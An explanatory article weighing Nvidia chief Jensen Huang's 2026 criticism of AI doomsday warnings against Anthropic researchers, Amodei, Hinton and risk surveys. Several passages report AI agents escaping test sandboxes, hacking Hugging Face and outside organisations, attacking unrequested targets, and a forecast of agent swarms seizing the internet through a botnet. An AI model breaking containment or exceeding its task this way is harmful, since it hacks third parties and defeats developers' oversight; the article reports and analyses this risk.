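# Jensen Huang's criticism of "cheap" AI doomsday warnings

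## What Huang said in Berlin and which warnings he was answering

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for chips used to train and run AI models. On Thursday 22 October 2026, at the last stop of a European tour, he said in Berlin that warnings of AI ending human civilisation were untrue, "made up" and "cheap". He had been arguing this since July. Unusually for a chip maker, his opponents included the heads of two companies that Nvidia supplies, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as several Anthropic researchers.

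The disagreement starts with whether AI could kill most or all people, and how likely that is. By October it was also about motives (who profits from frightening the public and who profits from calming it) and whether anyone should slow the technology down.

### The remarks

Huang gave the keynote at GTC, Nvidia's conference for developers and customers, in Berlin on Wednesday 21 October. According to *Protest over Nvidia chips in Russian drones interrupts Huang* (Stanciuc, 2026), protesters interrupted him to ask about Nvidia chips in Russian drones, and he asked them to let him get through his speech.

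Huang spoke about the doomsday warnings a day later. The news agency AFP filed one report of his remarks in English and another in French, and the two differ.

The English report, published by The Express Tribune as *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026), quotes one full sentence from Huang on the subject: "When you say that it will be the end of the human civilisation ..." AFP then quotes only fragments, in which he says such statements generate "headlines" and are "made up" and "cheap". AFP combined these fragments in the report's opening line, which says Huang called the warnings cheap attempts to grab headlines. This leaves the meaning of "cheap" unclear. He may have meant that the warnings are tawdry, that they are lazy, or that people who predict doom lose nothing by doing so, and each of those would be a different accusation.

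Huang wanted "responsible optimism" instead. He said that people who care about sustainability and the future beyond their own lives should build AI, and that nobody should try to "stifle" it.

In AFP's French text, published by Noovo Info as *Dangers de l'IA* (2026), Huang is speaking at a press conference that closed the two-day event, while in the English text he is addressing the conference. The French text has no equivalent of "cheap". In it, he calls the warnings an invention and says they thrive because they make headlines. Some of his other remarks appear more fully. He said business and political leaders should describe a future of optimism and not of fear. He also credited AI with a crucial role in financing new ways of generating electricity, which helps explain his slightly puzzling appeal to sustainability. Only the French text includes his remark that anyone who knows they are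 causing harm must stop at once.

That sentence partly corrects the impression left by AFP's English report, which describes Huang as an advocate of going full steam ahead and could lead readers to think he recognised no limit. He does recognise one, but it applies only to harm that is already under way and that the developer already knows about. Most of the people he was answering worry about harm that nobody has seen yet and that nobody could undo. A developer could follow Huang's rule scrupulously and still be working at full speed until such harm occurred.

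### Chips, labs and agents

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since. The company sells the processors used to train and run AI models. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Nvidia is a major partner and supplier to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* points out, so a general slowdown at the labs would presumably reduce its chip sales. But fear of AI running out of control can also sell chips, because the extra security needs hardware, as Hong (2026) notes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*. On 28 September Nvidia launched a security product of this kind, the Open Agent Safety Platform, which it says could have prevented the worst of the summer's incidents.

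Those incidents involved AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools, with little supervision. An agent told to find a flaw in a program may read the code, write a test, run it and try something else when the test fails, without a person approving each step. This independence makes agents useful, but it also makes it possible for them to "go rogue", which in ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) means acting beyond the task they were given.

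Developers have two defences against that. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, by means they would accept. The means matter because an agent that gets full marks on a test by breaking into the computer that marks it has, in a sense, pursued the goal. Containment, a cruder defence, means keeping a system under test inside a closed computing environment, or sandbox, so that nothing it tries has any effect outside. Developers can learn from an alignment failure if containment holds, but if both fail, people outside the test get hacked.

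Over the summer of 2026 both failed at several labs. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. According to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic beforehand. That makes the incidents easier to explain but isn't reassuring, since people will presumably keep switching off guardrails.

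A doomsday warning here means a public statement that AI could kill most or all people or end civilisation. Warnings about lost jobs are separate, although Huang tends to reject both together. In the July interview with Axios, he said it was "complete nonsense" that AI would be the end of humanity, and he said the same of the idea that it would destroy half of American jobs. The evidence on the two questions is almost entirely different, and someone could easily be right about one and wrong about the other.

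The Associated Press describes two broad types of doomsday scenario: an AI that improves itself until it controls people, and people who use AI as a weapon. According to AFP's French report, Huang was addressing the first type in Berlin. He criticised "doomers", a term he and the press use for people who think an AI doomsday is likely, and specifically those convinced that AI will escape human control. The same report mentions a warning of the second type from late September, when the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that AI in the wrong hands can now create viruses that would kill hundreds of millions of people, or cyberattacks that would paralyse the power grid. Gates's warning would apply even if AI stayed under human control, because it concerns people who use AI to do harm.

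### The warnings of September

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people. The warnings of September 2026 were new in that so many of the people making them worked on AI or had just stopped. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter asking for the means to slow down automated AI development.

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote on X, "by the end of the decade." Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views.

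Coxon worded the sentence carefully, which most of those readers probably did not notice. He was reporting what other people believe, and he wrote "could" and gave a date but no probability. The mechanism he had in mind was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quotes him as expecting that "superhuman systems that can hack anything" will soon exist and acquire real power and resources.

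He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares in it would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

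The young researcher's resignation letter might have been forgotten within a week if two senior Anthropic employees had not publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that this could happen in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) includes both statements. Marks was writing in a personal capacity, Nolan notes, and he added that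 researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

The Associated Press reported that two former Anthropic safety researchers spoke out that week. If Coxon was one of them, "safety researcher" describes him only loosely, since he worked on pre-training. According to the AP's summary, both complained that the existential threats from AI were getting too little attention, which is a claim about priorities and includes no date or probability.

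Axios had given the insiders' warnings their largest platform, but its editors wrote that nobody was describing a high-level threat that had already arrived. The fear was about what would follow once AI could improve itself. The editors also called the warnings vague and impossible to validate or appraise. That seems right about Coxon and Marks, but it is a little unfair to Hubinger, who gave a figure and a deadline, though he didn't explain how he arrived at the figure.

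Then, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the warning that moved governments and stock markets. He wrote that two developments had changed his mind about speed: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

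Given the rate of progress, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that hit Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to seize the whole internet. The agents would do this through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The damage would keep rising if models grew more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

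That is a forecast of what a system could do if developers leave a known fault uncorrected. It is not a forecast of extinction. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, reported it under a summary line about agent swarms taking over the internet "as soon as six months from now". The summary line gives the correct date but omits the conditions.

Amodei proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models so that safety work can catch up. He was explicit that this does not mean halting. Labs would take the time to align and safeguard the models they train, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to letting such evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. No single company could promise the larger steps, which were common limits among labs in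 democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay opens with a page on the benefits of AI, including cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so Huang's contrast between fearful people and optimistic ones doesn't fit its author well.

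Within hours, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, matched Amodei's call for a slower pace, and Elon Musk also agreed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*. Altman seems to have needed little persuading, since he and other OpenAI leaders had said some days before Coxon's post that AI was entering a phase Axios paraphrased as scary and uncontrollable. None of this coverage attributes a dated forecast of extinction to Altman.

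In Berlin, Huang denied that AI "will be" the end of human civilisation, but nobody who issued a warning in September had said it would. The boldest of them put the chance somewhere above one in ten over a decade, so survival could still be much more likely. If Huang's words are taken literally, he and Hubinger could both be right. The more charitable reading is that Huang was speaking loosely and meant that there is no real chance of it. He had said exactly that on American television a month earlier, and that claim does contradict the warnings.

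### The president's hoax

Donald Trump had answered the warnings before Huang did. On a visit to Ireland on Sunday 13 September, he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. The next day he published six posts about it on his social network, Truth Social. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) describes a post in which he called fears of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and likened them to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his two impeachments. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

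Trump wrote that the United States must not lose an AI race with China, and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as grounds for suspicion, and *Truth Social posts* (2026), an AFP report published by RTL Today, says he also accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel". But the question supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because if the rules would really ruin the companies, the executives who ask for them are unlikely to be doing it for the money.

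On the same Monday, Trump phoned Huang during an on-stage interview in Los Angeles, at a conference run by the hosts of the All-In podcast. Huang put him on speaker. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," the president told the audience. "The whole thing is a hoax." He added that opposition to AI helped people who did not want America to succeed, possibly including China. Huang replied that they were not going to let that happen.

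Reporters disagreed about whether Huang endorsed the word "hoax". Stanciuc wrote that he agreed with the president, while Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, wrote that he declined to call the fears a hoax. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* quotes Huang telling Trump "you saw through all of that". This strongly suggests that he agrees with Trump in substance, whatever he thinks of the word.

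After the call, though, Huang sounded quite different from Trump. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reported that Huang praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that people should take whistleblowers' warnings seriously. He called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but he also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel that they are out of control. He said this two days after Amodei's essay, and his position was probably much closer to the essay's than Trump would have liked.

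### Huang's statements in order

Scribner is the source for the Goldman Sachs and All-In lines below, and Hong for the G20 event, CBS and the press release.

- July, interview with Axios in Fort Worth, Texas: the end of humanity is "complete nonsense", and "science fiction" should not influence policy.
- Early September, G20 event: governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and leave "hypothetical, theoretical harm" alone.
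- Week of 7 September, Goldman Sachs conference in San Francisco: of the alarm about AI and cybersecurity, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem".
- 14 September, All-In Summit: the predictions are "not grounded in science", but a company that feels out of control should pause or pace itself.
- 18 September (excerpt) and 20 September (full broadcast), CBS News: there is a "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030, and leaders who spread doomsday narratives are "irresponsible".
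- 23 September, interview with the journalist Ezra Klein: the fullest statement of his case.
- 28 September, Nvidia press release: society will realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety".
- 22 October, Berlin: the warnings are "not true", "made up" and "cheap", and anyone knowingly causing harm must stop.

Dina saw Huang's position harden between the All-In Summit and CBS. Dina rightly distinguished between calling a prediction ungrounded in science, which means that the evidence for it is poor, and putting the chance at zero, which claims a great deal of evidence for the opposite. Huang made the remark about pacing on 14 September, not in August, so the change took four days, less time than Dina's headline suggests.

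Huang's position on speed has been more consistent than it looks. *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* (Shilov, 2026) leads with his advice to go as fast as possible "irrespective of anyone else", but in the same interview he said that the industry should go "not faster than we should" and that compromising safety "can't happen". These remarks fit together, and fit with what he said in Berlin, if he thinks each company should decide for itself when to slow down. He objects to slowdowns that a government imposes or that rivals agree on together. Amodei thinks no company in a race, including his own, can be trusted to slow down alone. This is probably the deepest practical difference between the two men, and it would remain even if they agreed on the odds of catastrophe.

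Taken together, Huang's statements make seven charges against the doomsday warnings:

1. They are false. The chance that AI ends the world by 2030 is zero.
2. They are unscientific. Huang calls them science fiction, and sees the real hazards as problems that engineers solve as a technology matures, as they did with cars.
3. They are badly forecast. He told Axios that policymakers should not restrict AI over scenarios that have not materialised.
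4. They are cheap. They win headlines, and on one reading of the word they cost the speaker nothing.
5. They are self-interested. He told CBS that the people spreading them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage".
6. They do harm. Frightening workers and companies away from AI is, he says, a greater danger than the ones the warnings describe.
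7. They give no reason for new rules. Governments should deal with harms that have actually occurred, and developers should keep going as fast as they safely can.

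## Is the chance of catastrophe zero?

Huang's charge that the warnings are false is harder to assess than it sounds, because he has worded it differently almost every time. His wordings run together at least four claims:

- The world will not end by 2030.
- AI will never end the world.
- The chance that it will is exactly zero.
- Nobody can put a scientific number on the chance.

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in the 2040s could accept the claim about 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose estimate Huang singles out, largely agrees that such numbers have no scientific basis.

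### Which of these Huang has asserted

When Huang told CBS that the chance was zero, he was talking about 2030. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, quotes him saying that "2030 is not going to be the end of the world". He presumably took the date from Coxon's post. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) similarly describes him as rejecting predictions that AI could destroy humanity in a few years. But even the summary line of Hong's article omits the year, giving Huang's estimate as a 0% chance of "AI doomsday".

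Huang has also dismissed the risk of catastrophe without giving a date. In July he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and he set no time limit. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists his belief that AI won't destroy the world as one of the three areas in which he is optimistic. The headline of TweakTown's *'AI doomsday is never going to happen'*, about his interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, attributes the word "never" to him. He has also been less sure. When an interviewer asked him about Elon Musk's prediction of a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, he declined to answer directly, according to TechSpot. In the same conversation he said that nobody really knows how AI will affect our lives.

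Five weeks before he said "made up" in Berlin, Huang called the 10% figure for extinction an invention at the All-In Summit, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), a Chinese account of the event. He repeated the criticism to Klein, saying, "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science." He added that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it, according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). Ruberry's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* (2026) notes that he said this as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the United Nations about the risks.

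This is a good objection to an estimate of 10%, but it applies equally to Huang's 0%, which nobody has measured either.

Failing to prove that a disaster will happen doesn't make its probability zero, just as failing to show that a bridge will fall doesn't show that it will stand. Placing the burden of proof on whoever predicts the disaster works as a rule for deciding what to assert, but not for assigning probabilities.

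Huang may not believe the chance of catastrophe is literally zero. He told CBS that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. In *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the Klein interview, 冷眸 (2026) concludes that Huang does not deny the risks but objects to people making a mystery of them. Huang also told Klein that if labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down". This suggests he isn't certain that nothing terrible could happen, although he may have had only ordinary harms in mind.

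The 2030 claim is the most defensible of the four, and also the least damaging to his opponents. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's minimum of 10% over a decade would mean a risk of only about 4% by the end of 2030. A risk of 10% to 20% spread evenly over thirty years would mean 1.5% to 3% by then. If the danger grows as models improve, the share of the total risk that falls before 2031 would be smaller still. Either forecast could therefore be right even if no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030.

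### Hinton's wild guess

Hinton is a computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models. News outlets report his estimate as either 10% or 10% to 20%, and they disagree about which event it refers to. In Scribner's report, Klein asks Huang about a 10% to 20% chance of "societal collapse". Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives the same range for AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades. These are different events, since a society can collapse and leave billions of people alive.

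Scribner calls the estimate recent and links to an interview that Hinton gave CNN on 12 August. In the transcript of CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* (2026), the anchor, Phil Mattingly, attributes to Hinton a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. Hinton neither repeats nor corrects the figure. He replies that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and calls it a gut feeling with no good evidence behind it, because people have never dealt with anything like this before. He doesn't mention societal collapse. The interview is therefore a poor source for the figure, though it does show what Hinton thinks of such estimates.

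On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Hinton said on the BBC's Newsnight that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to make a sensible one, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). The report attributes the original figure of more than 10% to Coxon, but it was Hubinger's. The single figure of 10% therefore has a basis in Hinton's words, and so presumably does the range, which he had been giving since at least 2024.

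Hinton also told Newsnight that it would be silly to say 1%, which is hard to reconcile with his other remarks. If nobody knows how to estimate the chance, nobody knows that 1% is wrong, and Hinton's gut feeling is no better a reason to rule out low numbers than Huang's is to rule out high ones.

His figure also doesn't look much like a measurement. He told Newsnight that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. A shift like that should raise the probability for any fixed period, yet he still says about 10%. He also told CNN that the idea that developers might build AI systems that care more about people than about themselves had made him "a little less scared" over the past year. The two changes may cancel out, but "10%" is more likely his way of saying that the risk is serious.

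He said more or less that in October, when he answered Huang in the Guardian. Constantin reports that he denied predicting anything specific and said he was pointing to a serious risk. He compared it to a bus that nobody would board if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison assumes that whoever gives the 10% figure has some grounds for it, which Huang disputes. A passenger who hears only that a stranger has a bad feeling about the bus might reasonably board anyway, perhaps after asking someone to check the brakes. The passenger should probably push harder for that check if the stranger designed the brakes.

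### What researchers and forecasters say

Surveys can at least show whether Hinton's view is unusual. The two best-known ones date from 2022 and 2023, before AI agents had broken into anyone's servers, so the answers might well be different today.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, giving different respondents different versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

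The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events). The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The Institute asked about human extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and separately about a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

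| Who answered | Event | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people cannot control AI | No date | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
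| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. The researchers' average estimates were between 14% and 19%, around two to three times the medians, because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Hinton's guess is therefore higher than the typical researcher's but well within the normal range. Huang's zero, if he means it for all time, is below the median of every group in the table.

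However, the wording matters a great deal. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the researchers who read the version about control gave a median twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the two medians can't both be right. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

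The same survey contains a still larger effect of this kind. Grace and colleagues asked the researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. That is nearly the same event, but the forecast for it was 2116, 69 years later.

Even the format of the answer can greatly change people's estimates. After its tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of about 2%. Others answered in odds, after seeing examples of rare events such as a death by lightning, and their median was roughly one in 30 million, more than half a million times lower. Many people who write "2%" probably mean "hardly at all" and have no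 practice with smaller numbers. The examples may also have lowered the second group's answers, so neither format is neutral. Experts should be less prone to these effects, but they may not be immune.

All this supports Huang's complaint about invented precision. The superforecasters help his case more than the general public does, because they routinely distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and their estimate was about an eighth of the experts'. But the same superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI got one that July, so their skill at forecasting elections evidently didn't carry over to AI very well.

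The claim that AI will *never* end the world is harder to defend than the claim that it won't do so this century. In 2023 the Institute had 11 forecasters who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spend weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) gives the median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 as about 20% among the worried and 0.12% among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave about a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, or a drastic fall in population or wellbeing), against 40% for the worried. This outcome is broader, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the dispute was evidently about timing. Sceptics who might agree with Huang about the risk in 2030 would disagree with him about the longer run.

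A smaller, more recent survey helps explain the split. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) questioned 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Huang belongs to the first camp. Only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such arguments. This weakens the appeal to their expertise, though it doesn't make them wrong, since unworried people have little reason to read about these arguments. Even so, 78% of all the experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

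These are still opinions rather than measurements, and Huang's remark that a number isn't scientific just because a scientist gave it applies to 2,778 scientists as well as to one. But the surveys do show that more than a few eccentrics, or a few executives with something to sell, think the chance is worth worrying about.

### Why zero is different from small

A guess can still be useful if evidence is able to change it. The standard way to revise a probability is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Take the odds before the evidence arrives, and multiply them by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

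new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone almost as sceptical as Huang gives a 0.1% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 999. They then see evidence that is 20 times more likely if AI is on that course than if it isn't. The odds become 20 to 999, or just under 2%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would make them 400 to 999, or about 29%. By the same rule, a person who starts at 10% and sees evidence 20 times more likely if AI is safe than if it isn't should drop to about 0.6%.

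A person who starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the evidence, because zero multiplied by 20, or by 20 million, is zero. Even after watching a swarm of AI agents take over the internet, they would have to conclude that it had some innocent explanation. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice against assigning a probability of zero "Cromwell's rule", after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule allows a probability of zero only for logical contradictions, and a hostile or badly aligned AI is not logically impossible.

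The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and most of the disagreement is about what the ratio should be. If agents escaped in the summer's incidents because the companies were careless, and careless companies would lose control of agents whether or not AI is dangerous in the long run, then the ratio is close to 1 and the incidents should hardly change anyone's estimate. Hinton told CNN that carelessness was part of the cause, and that the companies had been "a bit sloppy". But he also said that once outside, the agents had intentions and acted on them, which he found the scary part. Someone who had doubted that agents would do this should presumably change their estimate more. The incidents at three companies also don't count as three independent pieces of evidence if the same kind of carelessness caused them all.

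Dina points out that the labs themselves do not put the chance of catastrophe at zero. They publish risk estimates and capability thresholds, which only make sense if they expect to learn more about the risk. Nobody can say what evidence would change Huang's mind, because no evidence can raise an estimate of exactly zero.

### The case for rounding down

Huang was speaking on television and may have meant "0%" loosely, as people do when they say there is no chance of rain. If so, he was claiming that the chance of catastrophe is too small to act on, and there is a respectable case for that view.

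Part of the case for Huang's view is that extinction would be very hard to cause, especially by 2030. An AI would have about four years to acquire the means to kill even people on remote islands and in submarines, and it would have to do so with factories and laboratories that people currently run. A pandemic that killed nine people in ten would leave hundreds of millions alive. Huang has reason to be unconvinced by the reply that a superintelligence would find a way, because it relies on abilities that nobody can specify.

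He could also point to the lack of a base rate. Insurers can price car crashes because there are millions of them, whereas no technology has ever wiped out humanity. That record is limited evidence of safety, since anyone alive to look back will find that humanity has survived so far. It still counts for something, because near misses and partial disasters would leave survivors to record them, and most technologies have produced few. How reassuring the record is depends on what AI is compared with. Inventions as a group have an excellent record, but less capable species have usually fared very badly when they met more capable ones. Data can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on whether AI will remain a tool.

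Everyone has to ignore some risks. The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people should treat any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within the day and doesn't worry about it. Aircraft engineers treat a catastrophic failure as acceptable if they expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. Without some cut-off, people could extort anything by threatening a large enough disaster. A stranger could demand someone's wallet by threatening to destroy the galaxy, even if he gave no reason to believe he could do it.

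Whether the chance of extinction from AI can reasonably be rounded to zero depends on how large it is. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a chance of one in 30 million would mean about 280 expected deaths, and governments could sensibly focus on other problems. At Buffon's limit of one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would be 830,000, which is too many to ignore. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it would be over 30 million. Buffon's healthy man is a poor guide here because he was rounding off a risk to one person that he could do little about.

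A cut-off also fails when people apply it repeatedly. Suppose each month of AI development carried a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity. A developer who rounded every month down to zero would see no risk in ten years of work, although the total would be about 1.2%. Several labs can miss the total in the same way if each considers only its own contribution.

Large stakes don't settle the matter in favour of the warnings either, because a policy's value depends on how much it would reduce the risk and what harm it would do. Suppose the superforecasters are right that the risk is about 0.4%, and that a year's delay would cut it by a tenth. Counting only people now alive, the delay would save about 3 million lives in expectation. But roughly 62 million people die each year, so if AI medicine would soon prevent one death in twenty, a year without it would mean about 3 million more deaths,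 nearly cancelling the benefit. At a risk of 5%, the same delay would save about 40 million lives, far more than would be lost. Giving any weight to future generations would favour delay at both figures. Huang could therefore accept a risk of 0.4%, rather than zero, and still make a serious case for speed.

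## Do failed predictions discredit the warnings?

Huang's third charge concerns the people who issue the warnings. "Their track record is horrible," he told Klein, and then, as Scribner reports, he said it again with "literally" added. As an argument, this is roughly:

1. The people who issue doomsday warnings have predicted badly before.
2. Nobody should believe people who have predicted badly.
3. So nobody should believe their doomsday warnings.

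Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish as much as Huang needs. A bad record is a reason not to take someone's word, but it isn't evidence that the opposite is true, and it doesn't weaken an argument that listeners can check for themselves. If Hinton were a hopeless forecaster, his 10% estimate would be worthless, and the chance of catastrophe would have to be estimated from the remaining evidence.

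Huang also gave little evidence for the first premise. According to *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026), he cited only one prediction, Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton gave that advice at a conference in Toronto in 2016. As quoted by the podcast Data Skeptic, he compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that is already over the edge of the cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that in five years deep learning (the training of large neural networks) would outperform them, though he added that "it might be ten years". His deadlines were therefore 2021 and late 2026, and Huang brought the matter up shortly before the second.

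People who retell the story tend to drop the second deadline and change the prediction. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, for example, describes a prediction that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Hinton had said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, which is a claim about accuracy. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction (software will do the diagnosing) from the advice (stop training radiologists), and thinks only the prediction was within Hinton's expertise.

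The advice was terrible. American programmes offered a record 1,478 training places in radiology in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). Diagnostic radiology alone offered 1,239 places, up from 1,129 in 2022, and filled 98% of them (AuntMinnie, 2026). Radiologists' average pay rose 6.6% to $609,684 in 2025, while pay for doctors in general rose 2%, according to a survey by the doctors' network Doximity described in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*.

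Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals had listened to Hinton, a workforce of about 38,000 would now be missing five yearly classes of more than 1,000 doctors each. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* that patients already wait longer than they used to for someone to read their scans.

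The profession has grown only slightly faster than the population, though. Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* puts the rise in practising radiologists at about 12% between 2010 and 2022, which took them from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 Americans. These figures are good evidence that Hinton was wrong about his first five years, but they stop before the current generation of AI models, so we can't infer much from them about what AI is doing to radiology now.

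### What AI now does with a scan

Hinton's prediction has held up much better than his advice. Smithsonian magazine reports that by early 2026 American regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes radiologists using it to decide which scans to read first, improve images and help summarise reports.

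Most of these products do only one task on one type of image, such as checking chest scans for lung nodules. According to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, their performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that did not supply their training data.

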